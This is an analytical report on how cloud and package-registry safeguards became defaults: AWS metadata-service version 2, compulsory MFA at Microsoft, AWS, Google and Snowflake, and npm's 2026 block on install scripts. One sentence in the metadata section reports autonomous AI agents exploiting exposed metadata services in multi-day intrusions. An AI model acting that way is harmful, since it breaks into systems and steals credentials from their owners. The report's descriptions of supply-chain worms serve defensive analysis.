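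Other customers had already turned version 1 off and would have preferred an earlier default. When AWS announced its plan in 2023, InfoQ (2023) quoted a Reddit user whose comment began with "Finally". The user's company had needed to turn version 1 off on all its servers to comply with security rules.

### How far version 2 has spread

Datadog's studies track the share of its customers' AWS servers that enforce version 2 by refusing version 1 requests. The last column shows how much the unprotected share had shrunk since the previous study.

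| Study | Servers enforcing version 2 | Fall in the unprotected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | – |
| 2023 | 21% | 15% |
| 2024 | 32% | 14% |
| 2025 | About 50% | About 26% |

The last column is *r* in the replacement formula. If *r* stays at 26% a year, 95% of servers will enforce version 2 in about 2033. At the slower pace of 2022 to 2024, reaching 95% would take until about 2040.

However, the formula assumes that every replacement comes protected, and these didn't. In 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced version 2, compared with 10% of those over a year old. Suppose that owners replace a share *r* of all servers each year, that a share *p* of the replacements is protected, and that nobody changes a running server. If a share *s* is protected at the start, the protected share after *t* years is

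*p* − (*p* − *s*)(1 − *r*)^*t*

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the protected share approaches *p* instead of 100%. With *p* at 42%, the share could never have passed 42%, however quickly owners replaced their servers. A year later, it had reached about half, so a larger share of new servers must have come protected, or owners must have changed existing ones, unless the sample changed. Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist quoted in the 2024 study, had expected enforcement to level off soon, but the following year's rise was the largest in the series.

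Many owners could have enforced version 2 sooner with little effort. In 2024, 70% of servers had used only version 2 for the previous two weeks, but just 32% enforced it. Datadog concludes that all of the 70% could have enforced it without breaking anything. So on 38% of all servers, more than half of the unprotected ones, the software was ready and only the setting was missing. Owners can change this setting without restarting the server.

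Datadog's conclusion may be slightly too strong. Two weeks of logs could miss a program that runs once a month. The logs Datadog used record what programs do with their credentials, so they could also miss a script that uses version 1 only to look up the server's name. But even if a quarter of the 38% had a hidden problem, over a quarter of all servers could have enforced version 2 immediately.

Enforcement also varied more between customers than the averages show. In 2024, 22% of organisations enforced version 2 on none of their servers and 23% on all of them. The average organisation enforced it on 47% of its servers, compared with 32% of all servers, because the first figure gives a company with ten servers the same weight as one with ten thousand. Comparing the 47% with another year's share of all servers would therefore give the wrong trend.

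All these figures come from Datadog's customers. The 2022 study covered just over 600 organisations and the 2024 study covered thousands, so some of the early rise could come from a change in who was counted. Datadog acknowledges that using its own customers introduces bias but considers them varied enough to represent AWS users.

Neither series has a newer figure, because Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, no longer reports the share of servers enforcing version 2 or the share of storage that is public. It does give reasons to think the old weaknesses matter more now. The median cloud service had 16 serious known vulnerabilities in its software libraries in November 2026, up from 4 in February, because AI models have become good at finding them. Few of these flaws may involve SSRF, but each makes it more likely that an intruder can get at a server's credentials.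 Datadog also reports that autonomous AI agents have exploited exposed metadata services together with excessive permissions and long-lived credentials in intrusions lasting several days.

Version 2 doesn't protect against an intruder who can already run programs on the server, since those programs can request a token too. The Shai-Hulud family of malware, which spreads through software packages, looks for credentials in the metadata service this way. To limit the damage, customers can set rules that reject credentials used from outside their accounts or networks. In 2026, 55% of the organisations in Datadog's study had at least one such rule, up from 40% a year earlier, but most applied them to individual buckets and very few to the whole organisation.

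## Compulsory multi-factor login at cloud providers, 2019 to 2026

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, makes a stolen password much less useful. Microsoft began offering MFA to organisations in 2014, made it a default for new ones in October 2019 and started requiring it to manage its Azure cloud in October 2024. Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, made MFA the default for new customers in October 2024, after thieves used stolen passwords to access the data of more than 100 existing customers.

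### What a second factor stops

People reuse passwords, so a password stolen from one website often works on another. Attackers also try a few likely passwords on a huge number of accounts, which is called password spraying. Both attacks usually fail if the login also requires a code from the user's phone.

Phone codes have weaknesses of their own. A fake login page can collect both the password and the code and pass them to the real site within seconds. Malware can also steal the user's login cookie, which bypasses MFA. According to Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026), even approving a login in an authenticator app isn't truly resistant to phishing. A passkey, which is a cryptographic key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN, resists phishing because it works only on the site it belongs to.

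MFA also protects only the logins that require it. *Your MFA is on, and it did not apply* (Heaton, 2026) describes a password-spraying campaign from June 2026 that made 81 million login attempts and got into 78 Microsoft accounts at 64 organisations. Only eight of the organisations had no MFA at all. The attackers tried old stolen passwords through a sign-in method for outdated software, which can't prompt for a second factor.

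### Where the 99.2% figure comes from

Microsoft justifies compulsory MFA by claiming it can block more than 99.2% of account compromise attacks. The figure comes from a study by its own researchers, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which compared business accounts with and without MFA between April and September 2022.

Microsoft doesn't know how many accounts intruders get into, because many victims just change their password and tell nobody. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported behaviour such as drug use:

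1. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it.
2. The researchers used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of compromises this count had captured. The share was about 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for those without.
3. They divided each count by its share, which gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with MFA and 7.1 million without.

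These totals amount to 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of accounts without it. The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%.

The second step has a large effect on the result. The specialists found only ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, and most of the remaining gap comes from the estimate that they had missed far more of the compromised accounts without MFA. If they had found the same share of compromised accounts in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. The organisations also chose whether to use MFA. Those that did may have had better passwords and fewer outdated login methods, which would make MFA look more effective than it is.

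A second test in the same paper avoids some of these problems. It covered 7,861 MFA-protected accounts whose passwords had leaked and which attackers had definitely tried to enter. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed about 1% of the time.

Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which MFA and similar login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

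Microsoft used to quote a higher figure, that more than 99.9% of compromised accounts lacked MFA. But only about 9% of organisations' users ever encountered MFA at the time, according to *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020), so about 91% of compromised accounts would have lacked it even if MFA gave no protection. Adjusting the 99.9% figure for this gives a risk reduction of about 99%, close to the later estimate.

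### From option to default at Microsoft

Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that use of multi-factor login was still at 9% "despite marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops". He thought most small businesses just wanted working email and wouldn't change their security settings until they were hacked.

In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults, a package of settings for new organisations. It requires every user to register for multi-factor authentication, prompts for the second factor mainly when someone uses a new device or app, and blocks older programs that can't prompt for one. Administrators can turn the package off. The lag from option to default was about five years, or slightly more for some customers, because Microsoft was still extending the package to all new organisations in January 2020.

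By then more than 60,000 new organisations had security defaults, and only a few hundred organisations had opted out. New customers had no old software that the defaults could break. In this respect, security defaults were more like the 3% plan in the pension studies than the unpopular 12% plan.

Existing organisations kept their old settings until 2022. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022) announced that Microsoft would turn on security defaults for organisations that had never changed their security settings, starting with those not using older login programs. Administrators could postpone the change for 14 days or opt out. Microsoft expected the change to protect another 60 million accounts.

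Weinert also reported that organisations with security defaults suffered 80% less compromise than organisations overall. This is well below 99%, partly because the comparison group included many organisations that already used MFA.

Google measured a smaller effect on consumers. In 2021 it began automatically enrolling people in 2-Step Verification, its name for MFA. In February 2022 it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that compromises among them had fallen by 50%. Google already checked suspicious logins to these accounts, so there were probably fewer compromises left for MFA to prevent. The 80% and 50% figures are a better guide than the 99% figure to what a provider gains by changing a default, because many of the affected accounts already have some protection.

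### Compulsory MFA for Azure

Microsoft's security defaults didn't cover organisations that had opted out or written their own login rules. In August 2024 the company announced that it would require multi-factor authentication from everyone who manages Azure resources.

The first phase of Microsoft's multi-factor login requirement began in October 2024 and covered the websites where administrators manage Azure. Microsoft reported that the requirement had reached 100% of Azure customers in March 2025. However, its instructions from July 2025 still let customers with complex systems postpone the first phase until 30 September, so some may have gone without it after March.

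The second phase covers command-line tools and other software that people use to change Azure resources. CRN's *Microsoft Details Phased Mandatory MFA Rollout For Azure Users* gave the original start date as early 2025. Microsoft later moved it to 1 September and then to 1 October 2025, and let customers postpone it until 1 July 2026. An administrator can still ask Microsoft support to lift the requirement temporarily.

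Microsoft allows no permanent opt-out, even for test systems or emergency accounts, so this is the stricter kind of enforced default. However, Microsoft doesn't enforce it in its separate clouds for governments, and people using the second-phase tools can view resources without MFA but need it to make changes. MFA was optional on the main website for about ten years before Microsoft required it.

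Microsoft no longer regards text messages as a secure second factor. It made passkeys the default on 1 September 2026 and plans to stop sending codes by text or phone call to most users in February 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). An organisation that adopted text codes just in time for the July 2026 deadline would have to change again within seven months, or pay another company to send the codes.

### AWS and Google Cloud

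AWS had offered MFA since 2009 but first required it in May 2024. The requirement initially applied only to the root user, the login with full control over an account, in accounts that companies use to manage their other accounts. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS widening scope of MFA programme after early success*, AWS began with its largest customers. It extended the requirement to standalone accounts in June 2024, and AWS (2025) announced in June 2025 that it covered root users of every account type.

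AWS had promised the last step for spring 2025 and roughly kept to that date. The rule's narrow scope probably helped, since it covers only root logins and few automated programs should be logging in as root. SC Media's *AWS expands MFA requirements following strong adoption rates* reports that more than 750,000 root users had turned on MFA by late 2024.

Google was more ambitious and has taken longer. In *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud*, Upadhyay (2024) promised that Google would start requiring MFA in early 2025 for everyone who signed in with a password, and by the end of that year for people who signed in through another company's login system. Google had offered 2-Step Verification since 2011.

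Google Cloud began requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA) for personal accounts in May 2025. For company accounts with passwords, it moved the date first to the last quarter of 2025, then to 15 September 2026 and finally to 20 October 2026. Companies can extend the deadline by 90 days, to January 2027, or opt out altogether. Google has no date for people who use another login system, although many of their employers may already require MFA there. So for most companies, Google Cloud's MFA is a default that an administrator can switch off, unlike Azure's.

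### The Snowflake thefts

In the spring of 2024, thieves logged in to Snowflake customers' databases with stolen usernames and passwords, copied the data and tried to extort the owners. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 100 affected customer environments. The Register later put the number at more than 160 and noted that none had multi-factor authentication turned on. The stolen data included information on nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers.

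Snowflake offered MFA before the thefts, but users had to sign up for it themselves. Snowflake did not give administrators a policy for requiring it across a company until July 2024. That month it also signed the US government's voluntary Secure by Design pledge. In October, about six months after the AT&T theft, it made MFA the default for password logins in new customer accounts.

Protecting existing customers took much longer. In late 2024 Snowflake announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved the final date to August 2026, then in October 2025 moved it again, to October 2026, after customers complained that the intermediate deadlines were too complicated.

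Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gave the final schedule in three stages. Between September 2025 and January 2026, people needed MFA to sign in with a password on Snowflake's website. Between May and July 2026, Snowflake extended the rule to other software, but only for new users. From August to October 2026, the rule was to cover everyone.

Apart from AWS, all the providers here missed the dates they first announced.

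| Requirement | First announced date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Azure command-line tools | Early 2025 | October 2025, or July 2026 with postponement |
| Google Cloud, company accounts with passwords | Early 2025 | October 2026, with an opt-out |
| Google Cloud, other login systems | End of 2025 | None |
| Snowflake, all password-only logins | November 2025 | August to October 2026 |

### Programs that can't answer a prompt

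Much of Snowflake's difficulty came from service accounts, which programs use to log in without a person present. Suppose a shop has a program that copies the day's sales into Snowflake at three in the morning. If Snowflake requires a code, nobody is there to type it, and the copy fails. Supermetrics, a company whose software sends data to Snowflake, warned that customers who kept using passwords should expect ten or more prompts per transfer.

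These programs need a different safeguard, such as key-pair authentication. The program signs its login request with a stored private key, and Snowflake checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can't guess the private key or find it in a list of reused passwords, but could still copy it, and it is long-lived. Snowflake also supports a method in which the cloud platform running the program confirms the program's identity, so there is no stored secret to steal.

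Snowflake can't make this change alone because customers first have to find and update every program that uses the old method, as with version 1 of AWS's metadata service. Cybersecurity Dive reported that most logins to Snowflake came from programs and that customers typically took up to a year to move them. Snowflake's original plan allowed about a year, which left almost no room for delays.

To keep programs running in the meantime, Snowflake created a temporary account type, LEGACY_SERVICE, which could still use a password. Other companies then built products that relied on this exemption. *Action Required*, a notice from Keboola, which moves data in and out of Snowflake, warned that one of the company's tools created these accounts by default. Some customers might also not have known that an important process depended on a password, because nobody ever logged in by hand.

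Many employees reach Snowflake through reporting tools such as Power BI, some of which couldn't ask for a second factor. Existing users could therefore keep logging in through them with only a password until the last stage of Snowflake's rollout of compulsory multi-factor login.

Azure has a similar difficulty because some customers run scripts under ordinary user accounts, which need MFA, although Microsoft exempts accounts designed for programs. Service accounts explain less of Google's delay, because Google's MFA requirement doesn't apply to them directly and its command-line tool has no MFA requirement of its own.

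Providers could reduce the delay by distinguishing accounts used by people from those used by programs earlier, as Snowflake eventually did on its website. Exempting programs leaves some accounts open to the method the thieves used in 2024, but providers should still protect the rest.

According to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub*, some people who sign in through their employer's login system still have an old Snowflake password without MFA. Even if Snowflake requires MFA at the next login, a thief with that password could log in first and register their own phone as the second factor. Administrators therefore also need to delete unused passwords.

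As of December 2026, about two and a half years after the thefts, it is unclear whether Snowflake has finished the last stage of enforcement for existing customers. Keboola scheduled the block for 7 to 14 September 2026 on the Snowflake accounts it runs and called those dates final, which suggests that the rollout was under way. The planned period ended in October, but Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) had offered customers extensions, and Snowflake does not appear to have announced completion. Snowflake's *単一要素パスワードサインインの廃止計画* exempts trial accounts, accounts that customers create to share data with outsiders, and Snowflake's separate Postgres database service, so even a finished rollout would not cover them.

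## Warnings about npm install scripts, 2016 to 2026

Developers bring strangers' code onto their machines whenever they install a software package. In January 2016, the software developer Sam Saccone warned that a worm could spread through npm's install scripts. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread in much the way he had described, and npm turned those scripts off by default ten months later.

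### What happens during an installation

JavaScript developers share reusable code as packages, mostly through npm's public registry. A package usually relies on other packages, called its dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, and npm fetches them all. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. In the applications Datadog examined in 2026, 86% of npm dependencies were installed only because another package needed them.

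Any of these packages can include an install script. A legitimate script might compile code for the developer's type of computer or download a browser for testing. But every install script runs with all the developer's permissions, so it can also read private files and saved credentials and send them elsewhere. It runs even if the developer never uses the package's code.

Few npm packages need an install script. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found that only 2.2% of packages had one. A search of those scripts for suspicious terms, such as commands that download files, flagged 74 packages. Eleven were malicious and sent users' data to an outside address, and the other 63 were harmless.

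The low percentage doesn't limit the danger much, because an attacker who takes over a package can add a script to its next version. Attackers can also trick people into installing the wrong package, for example by giving it a name that differs from a popular package's by one letter. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a collection of 1,232 documented attacks that relied on confusing names.

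### The 2016 warning and npm's reply

Saccone's *npm hydra worm disclosure* explained how three ordinary features of npm could combine to spread a worm. Projects accepted small updates to their dependencies without anyone approving them. npm kept developers logged in until they manually logged out, so an install script could publish packages in their name, and nearly everyone used the same registry. A worm that ran on one maintainer's machine could therefore add itself to their packages and reach everyone who installed them, including other maintainers.

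Saccone's example was PhoneGap, a tool for building phone apps. It had 463 dependencies, and 276 npm accounts could release new versions of them. If any of those account holders installed an infected package, the worm could reach PhoneGap.

Saccone reported the problem on 4 January 2016. Four days later npm confirmed that install scripts worked as intended and that it had no plans to change them. In March, when the CERT Coordination Center published the warning, npm said it had decided by "balancing security against utility". It argued that any measure short of disabling scripts would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do, which no software can do reliably.

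Instead, npm planned to stop a worm after it appeared. In its post, npm said it monitored how often people published packages, so a spreading worm would set off alarms. It could then halt all publishing while it removed the infected packages. Users who wanted more protection could add the `--ignore-scripts` flag to a command or turn the setting on permanently.

That flag disabled every install script, including those in the user's own project, and npm had no way to list exceptions. A developer who needed one package's script had to remember to run it separately.

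npm was right that it couldn't reliably detect malicious scripts, but it didn't need to. It could have blocked scripts from all dependencies and let users approve the few they needed, as it eventually did in 2026.

### Bruant's plan for a safer default

In April 2016 the developer David Bruant objected in *Defeating the npm worm* that npm had left the threat in place by not changing its defaults. He argued that new users would never see the blog posts about the flag, and that people who reinstalled npm would forget to set it again. He also doubted that npm's alarms would work, because a worm could avoid triggering them by publishing no more often than its victims normally did.

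Bruant quoted an npm developer who had called the script problem "a cost of doing business with user-contributed content". He replied that npm could reduce that cost by giving scripts only the access they needed.

Bruant proposed isolating install scripts rather than turning them off. He argued that people would still need the scripts and would run them by hand without reading them. Under his proposal, a script could read and write files in the project's folder, but could not change the file that lists the project's dependencies or access anything else on the computer. He built a working demonstration with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers.

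Under his timetable, npm would first offer isolation as an option called `--safe` and test it on many packages to see which ones broke. After about a year, it would make isolation the default and offer `--unsafe` to anyone who still wanted the old behaviour. Even if the work had taken twice as long as he expected, the safer default would have arrived about seven years before Shai-Hulud.

Isolation would have kept scripts from reading the login details that npm saved in the user's home folder, which a worm needs to spread. However, a malicious script could still have changed other code in the project, which the developer might later have run without isolation. Bruant's demonstration also required Docker and administrator rights, which he admitted was unreasonable for ordinary users, so npm would have had to build something simpler.

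### Shai-Hulud, axios and Mastra

Attackers used install scripts in simpler ways before they built a worm. *Make install scripts opt-in*, npm's 2026 proposal for the new default, reports that North Korean hackers published packages in 2024 and 2025 with names similar to those of real packages. The install scripts in these fake packages stole browser passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

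The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 closely resembled the one Saccone had described. Its install script stole maintainers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their other packages. npm had planned to halt a worm once it appeared, but Shai-Hulud still compromised more than 500 packages.

The stolen data could give attackers access to other systems. Datadog reports that the security company GitGuardian found hundreds of cloud credentials in data leaked by a later version, Shai-Hulud 2.0. A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud could also run commands on a victim's cloud servers.

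In March 2026 attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a library that programs use to send web requests. Developers download axios more than 100 million times a week. The attackers left the library's main code unchanged and added a dependency that axios never used. The dependency's only purpose was to run an install script that gave the attackers remote control of the computer that ran it.

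On 17 June 2026 attackers compromised 57 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and published more than 286 malicious versions. These counts don't measure how many people the attackers harmed. Download totals don't either, because a package with millions of downloads may be malicious for only a few hours, and automated build systems may download it many times for the same company.

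### Does blocking install scripts help?

A common objection to disabling install scripts is that an attacker can put the malware in the package's own code, which developers will run anyway. npm made a similar point in 2016, warning that `--ignore-scripts` does not protect anyone who goes on to use a malicious package.

The npm proposal gives several reasons why install scripts are still worse. They run on machines that never use the package, such as servers that only assemble a website's files. A developer who mistypes a package name has no time to notice the mistake before the script runs. Some companies also install packages automatically when an outsider suggests a change to their code, so a new dependency can run its script before anyone has reviewed the change.

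The axios attack supports npm's case, since axios never used the malicious package and only the install script made it dangerous. However, blocking install scripts removes attackers' quickest and most reliable method, but they can switch to others, as they did when Microsoft blocked Office macros.

### How the default changed

Other package managers blocked these scripts before npm did. Version 10 of pnpm, another program for installing the same packages, turned off dependencies' scripts by default when it was released on 7 January 2025. Bun, a newer competitor to Node.js, has blocked them since it could first install packages. It makes exceptions for packages the user has listed and for about 400 that its developers trust.

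pnpm made the change eight months before Shai-Hulud and eighteen months before npm, so a safer default was practical by early 2025. npm had a harder job in one respect, because it comes with Node.js, the standard program for running JavaScript outside a browser. pnpm's users had deliberately chosen another tool and may have been more willing to fix what broke.

Some of the earlier delay also had a technical reason. When developers proposed in 2021 that npm block install scripts, others objected that too many packages needed them to compile code. Many popular packages have since started to supply precompiled versions for each type of computer, which npm can select without running a script.

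npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, introduced three restrictions:

1. It doesn't run dependencies' install scripts unless the user has approved them. It also blocks the compilation step that npm used to start automatically when it found a certain build file. Scripts in the user's own project still run.
2. It refuses dependencies that come directly from Git, the system developers use to track changes to code. Such a package could include a settings file that replaced the user's Git program with a malicious one.
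3. It refuses dependencies from web addresses outside the registry.

The build file mattered because attackers had already started using it to run code without declaring an install script, so scanners that looked only for declared scripts missed the attacks (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). The Git problem also undermined npm's 2016 advice, because the replacement program ran even with `--ignore-scripts` on.

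| Restriction | Available as an option | Default in npm | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No install scripts | By January 2016 | July 2026, for dependencies | At least ten and a half years |
| No dependencies from Git | February 2026 | July 2026 | Under five months |
| No dependencies from other web addresses | May 2026 | July 2026 | Under two months |

GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* introduced the Git option and announced that it would become the default in version 12. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced the option for web addresses.

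The length of the lag for install scripts depends on which option is counted as the safeguard. The old flag had existed for more than a decade, but npm offered selective approval, the more practical option, only from version 11.16, a few weeks before it became the default. Most of the delay therefore came before npm built selective approval.

### The approval list

Users approve or refuse each package's scripts in `allowScripts`, a list in the project's main settings file. npm silently skips the scripts of refused packages. If a package isn't on the list, nobody has reviewed it, so npm warns about its scripts.

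Several details in the npm proposal make the list harder to abuse:

- npm reads only the list in the user's own project, so a dependency can't approve itself.
- The approval command normally records the installed version, so a later version needs a new approval. Users can approve every version of a package, but they can't approve an open-ended range such as "5.0 or later".
- npm checks where it got the package instead of trusting the name inside it, because a malicious package can contain another package's name.

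This is the weaker kind of enforced default, because one command approves every waiting script. A developer in a hurry may run it without reading anything, as many Office users did when they enabled macros. Gooding notes that npm shows which command a script will run but not what that command does, such as whether it contacts the internet. One contributor has proposed a report that would show what the command does.

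Developers had about a month's formal notice. On 9 June, GitHub (2026) explained all three changes and asked people to install npm 11.16 or newer, which still ran install scripts but warned about any that version 12 would block. Developers could approve the scripts they needed before upgrading, so that those scripts would still run in version 12.

### What broke

Two groups of packages still depended on install scripts. Some, such as bcrypt, which protects stored passwords, compile code during installation. Others, such as the testing tools Cypress and Playwright, which need browsers, download a large program separately. Users have to approve these scripts or get the missing files another way.

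When npm 12 skips an install script, it prints a warning and completes the installation. This avoids stopping a project over a script it may not need, but if a package needed the script to compile code, the program may crash later, when it tries to use that package. Companies can choose a stricter setting that stops the installation instead.

*A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts* (2026), a post on the forum of the programming tool Node-RED, urged package authors to find alternatives to the scripts before the release.

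npm dropped one unrelated change that would have made upgrading harder. Version 12 was going to stop with an error if it found an unknown setting in a configuration file, and many companies had old settings there. Gooding reports that npm went back to showing a warning. Keeping that error could have delayed the security improvements without making anyone much safer.

### Who has npm 12?

Most people get npm with Node.js, so the bundled version determines their default. In June 2026, npm asked the Node.js team to include npm 12 in Node 24 and Node 26, which most users had, instead of waiting for the next major version of Node (npm, 2026). Node's rules allow a disruptive change in a supported version if it improves security, although npm acknowledged that earlier changes of this kind had been contentious.

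This doesn't seem to have happened by October. Realtime JSer.info's *Node.js 26.11.0 (Current)* (2026) reports that the Node 26 release from early that month moved only to npm 11.20. Lau's *Node.js 26.13.0 (LTS)* (2026) announced that Node 26 became the long-term support version on 28 October, with updates until April 2029. Node Weekly's *Node security releases to fix a Brotli flaw* (2026) called Node 26 the new version to target for production.

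A day later, *Node.js 27.0.0-alpha.0.0.0 (Alpha)* (Gonzaga, 2026) listed npm 12.1 among the breaking changes in an early test version of Node 27. So people who install the recommended version of Node.js apparently still get npm 11, which runs install scripts by default. The lag continues for them, although anyone who installs the latest npm has had the new default since July.

Neither npm nor the Node.js team appears to have published the share of users on npm 12, and organisations have adopted it at different speeds. Chainguard (2026), which supplies ready-made software images for servers, planned to pass the new defaults on to its customers on 27 July.

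WordPress, the website software, has been slower. In early 2026, johnbillion's ticket *Implement `ignore-scripts` to harden npm usage* proposed blocking install scripts because of Shai-Hulud, and noted that WordPress had just added an install script of its own. The project later removed that script but put its upgrade to npm 12 on hold. Another contributor then proposed applying the same restrictions in npm 11. That patch requires npm 11.18 or later, because two earlier versions wrongly rejected ordinary packages when users blocked outside web addresses. In early November the patch was still waiting for a second opinion.

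Attacks continued after npm 12 came out. Four weeks later, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a new worm in more than 400 packages. The same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a count three times as high. In September, the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new package releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

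npm 12 can't keep attackers from taking over a maintainer's account and publishing a malicious version, but it can keep unapproved scripts in that version from running, so these attacks don't show that the new default failed. In October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) still described install scripts as the way these worms start. Attackers would probably have moved to other methods if most installations blocked scripts, so their continued use of scripts suggests that many machines still run them.

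### Waiting before installing a new release

Another safeguard is a waiting period, during which a package manager ignores new versions. It relies on other people finding malware before the period ends. Datadog recommends waiting periods because the community usually identifies and contains hijacked packages within a few hours. Unlike blocking install scripts, a waiting period can also protect against malware in a package's main code.

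Since version 11, released on 28 April 2026, pnpm has by default refused to install package versions published less than 24 hours earlier. npm has offered a similar setting, `min-release-age`, since February 2026 but leaves it off by default. This case is therefore still open, with a lag of more than nine months so far. GitHub's announcement of the February npm release promoted two other features but didn't mention this setting, so many users may not know it exists.

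Datadog found that 60% of the organisations it studied were running package versions released less than 24 hours earlier. The figure covers several programming languages, not only JavaScript. Nearly all new versions are harmless, but organisations that adopt them this quickly could receive a malicious release before anyone has had time to find it.

The same study found such versions in 21% of cloud applications. If each application independently had a 21% chance of containing a day-old version, an organisation would need only four applications to pass a 60% chance of having at least one that did (1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 61%).

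The main drawback of a waiting period is that it delays security fixes as well as malware. This drawback has become more serious because AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster. Datadog cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so waiting can be especially risky on the first day.

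According to its changelog, npm lets users exempt chosen packages from the wait and warns them when the wait blocks a security fix. Exemptions reduce the delay to security fixes, but a permanent one also lets in a malicious version of the package on the day it is released. Exempting only the version that contains the urgent fix would be safer.

A 24-hour wait looks like a reasonable default if users can easily make such exceptions. Most updates are not urgent, and a day is long enough to catch many hijacked packages. A week-long wait is harder to justify as a default because it delays fixes by six more days and, if Datadog is right about detection times, adds relatively little protection. Neither would stop malware that stays hidden until the wait is over.

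Waiting to install new releases should still work if everyone does it, because security companies scan releases automatically and don't need victims to alert them to attacks. The greater risk is that attackers learn to get past the scanners.

### Package systems without this problem

Some programming languages never needed this change, because their package systems don't run dependencies' code during installation.

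| Package system | Language | Can a dependency run code during installation? |
|---|---|---|
| Go modules | Go | No, by design |
| Maven Central | Java | No, by design |
| Composer | PHP | No, except for plugins the user approves |
| NuGet | C# and other .NET languages | No, since a 2017 change in how projects list packages |
| PyPI | Python | Yes, from source code, but not from the ready-made packages most people install |
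| RubyGems | Ruby | Yes, when a package compiles code |

Under these designs, a malicious Go or Java package can still do harm when a program uses it, but the designers never had to break existing packages to remove install scripts.

NuGet is the closest comparison with npm because its packages already used install scripts. It dropped the scripts only for projects that adopted the new way of listing packages. Older projects kept working but were still exposed to the risk until their owners converted them.

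## Publishing accounts and build systems, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can publish a malicious version of someone else's package by stealing a maintainer's login or taking over the system that builds the package. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, began offering two-factor login in May 2019 and has required it of everyone since January 2024. npm began offering it in October 2017, but some npm tokens that skip the second factor can still publish packages until at least January 2027.

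### From a reused password to a false update

On 12 July 2018 an attacker got into the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) explains that the maintainer had reused the password on several sites and had not turned on two-factor login. The attacker had presumably found the password in data leaked from another site.

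The attacker created a publishing token in the account and used it to release malicious versions of two packages, including eslint-scope. The attacker did not need access to ESLint's source code, because npm accepted a new version from anyone with a valid token. An install script in each malicious version sent the attacker the user's npm settings file, which typically contains that user's publishing tokens. The attacker could then have used those tokens to do the same to other people's packages.

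A user reported the compromised version of eslint-scope 37 minutes after it appeared, and npm removed it 80 minutes later. By then, according to Trend Micro's *ESLint Submodules Hacked*, the attack had exposed the login details of an estimated 4,500 users. That evening npm revoked every token created before 12:30 UTC, which made the stolen ones useless. But npm only recommended two-factor login to package authors in its incident log, *Compromised version of eslint-scope published* (2018).

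### Two-factor login and the tokens that skip it

PyPI began requiring two-factor login for new users in August 2023 and for everyone else less than five months later. The requirement for new users came four years and three months after two-factor login became an option. Publishers can't opt out, so this is the stricter kind of enforced default.

npm started with its most popular packages. In February 2022 it required two-factor login of people who maintained the 100 packages that most others depended on. It extended the rule to the top 500 in May and, in November, to packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. Only in December 2025 did npm make the requirement the default for all new packages, and existing packages kept their settings.

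A compulsory second factor can still be weak. In July 2025, phishers relayed victims' one-time codes through a fake PyPI login page and published two malicious releases of the num2words package, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team* (2026). PyPI now asks users of these codes to confirm logins from new devices by email. At the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant second factor.

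Automated publishing has the same problem as Snowflake's service accounts, because a program can't enter a second-factor code. In March 2023 npm, which the code-hosting company GitHub has owned since 2020, introduced tokens that a maintainer can limit to particular packages. GitHub's *General availability of granular access token on npm* (2023) noted that these tokens could publish without a second factor.

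After the Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub began to restrict npm's tokens. In November 2025 it limited new publishing tokens to 90 days and made them require two-factor login by default. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced on 9 December that npm had revoked all classic tokens, the older, long-lived kind. The revocation came three weeks later than planned. Logging in from a developer's own computer now produces a credential that lasts two hours. npm had revoked all its tokens in a day during the 2018 emergency, but it then kept issuing long-lived ones for seven years.

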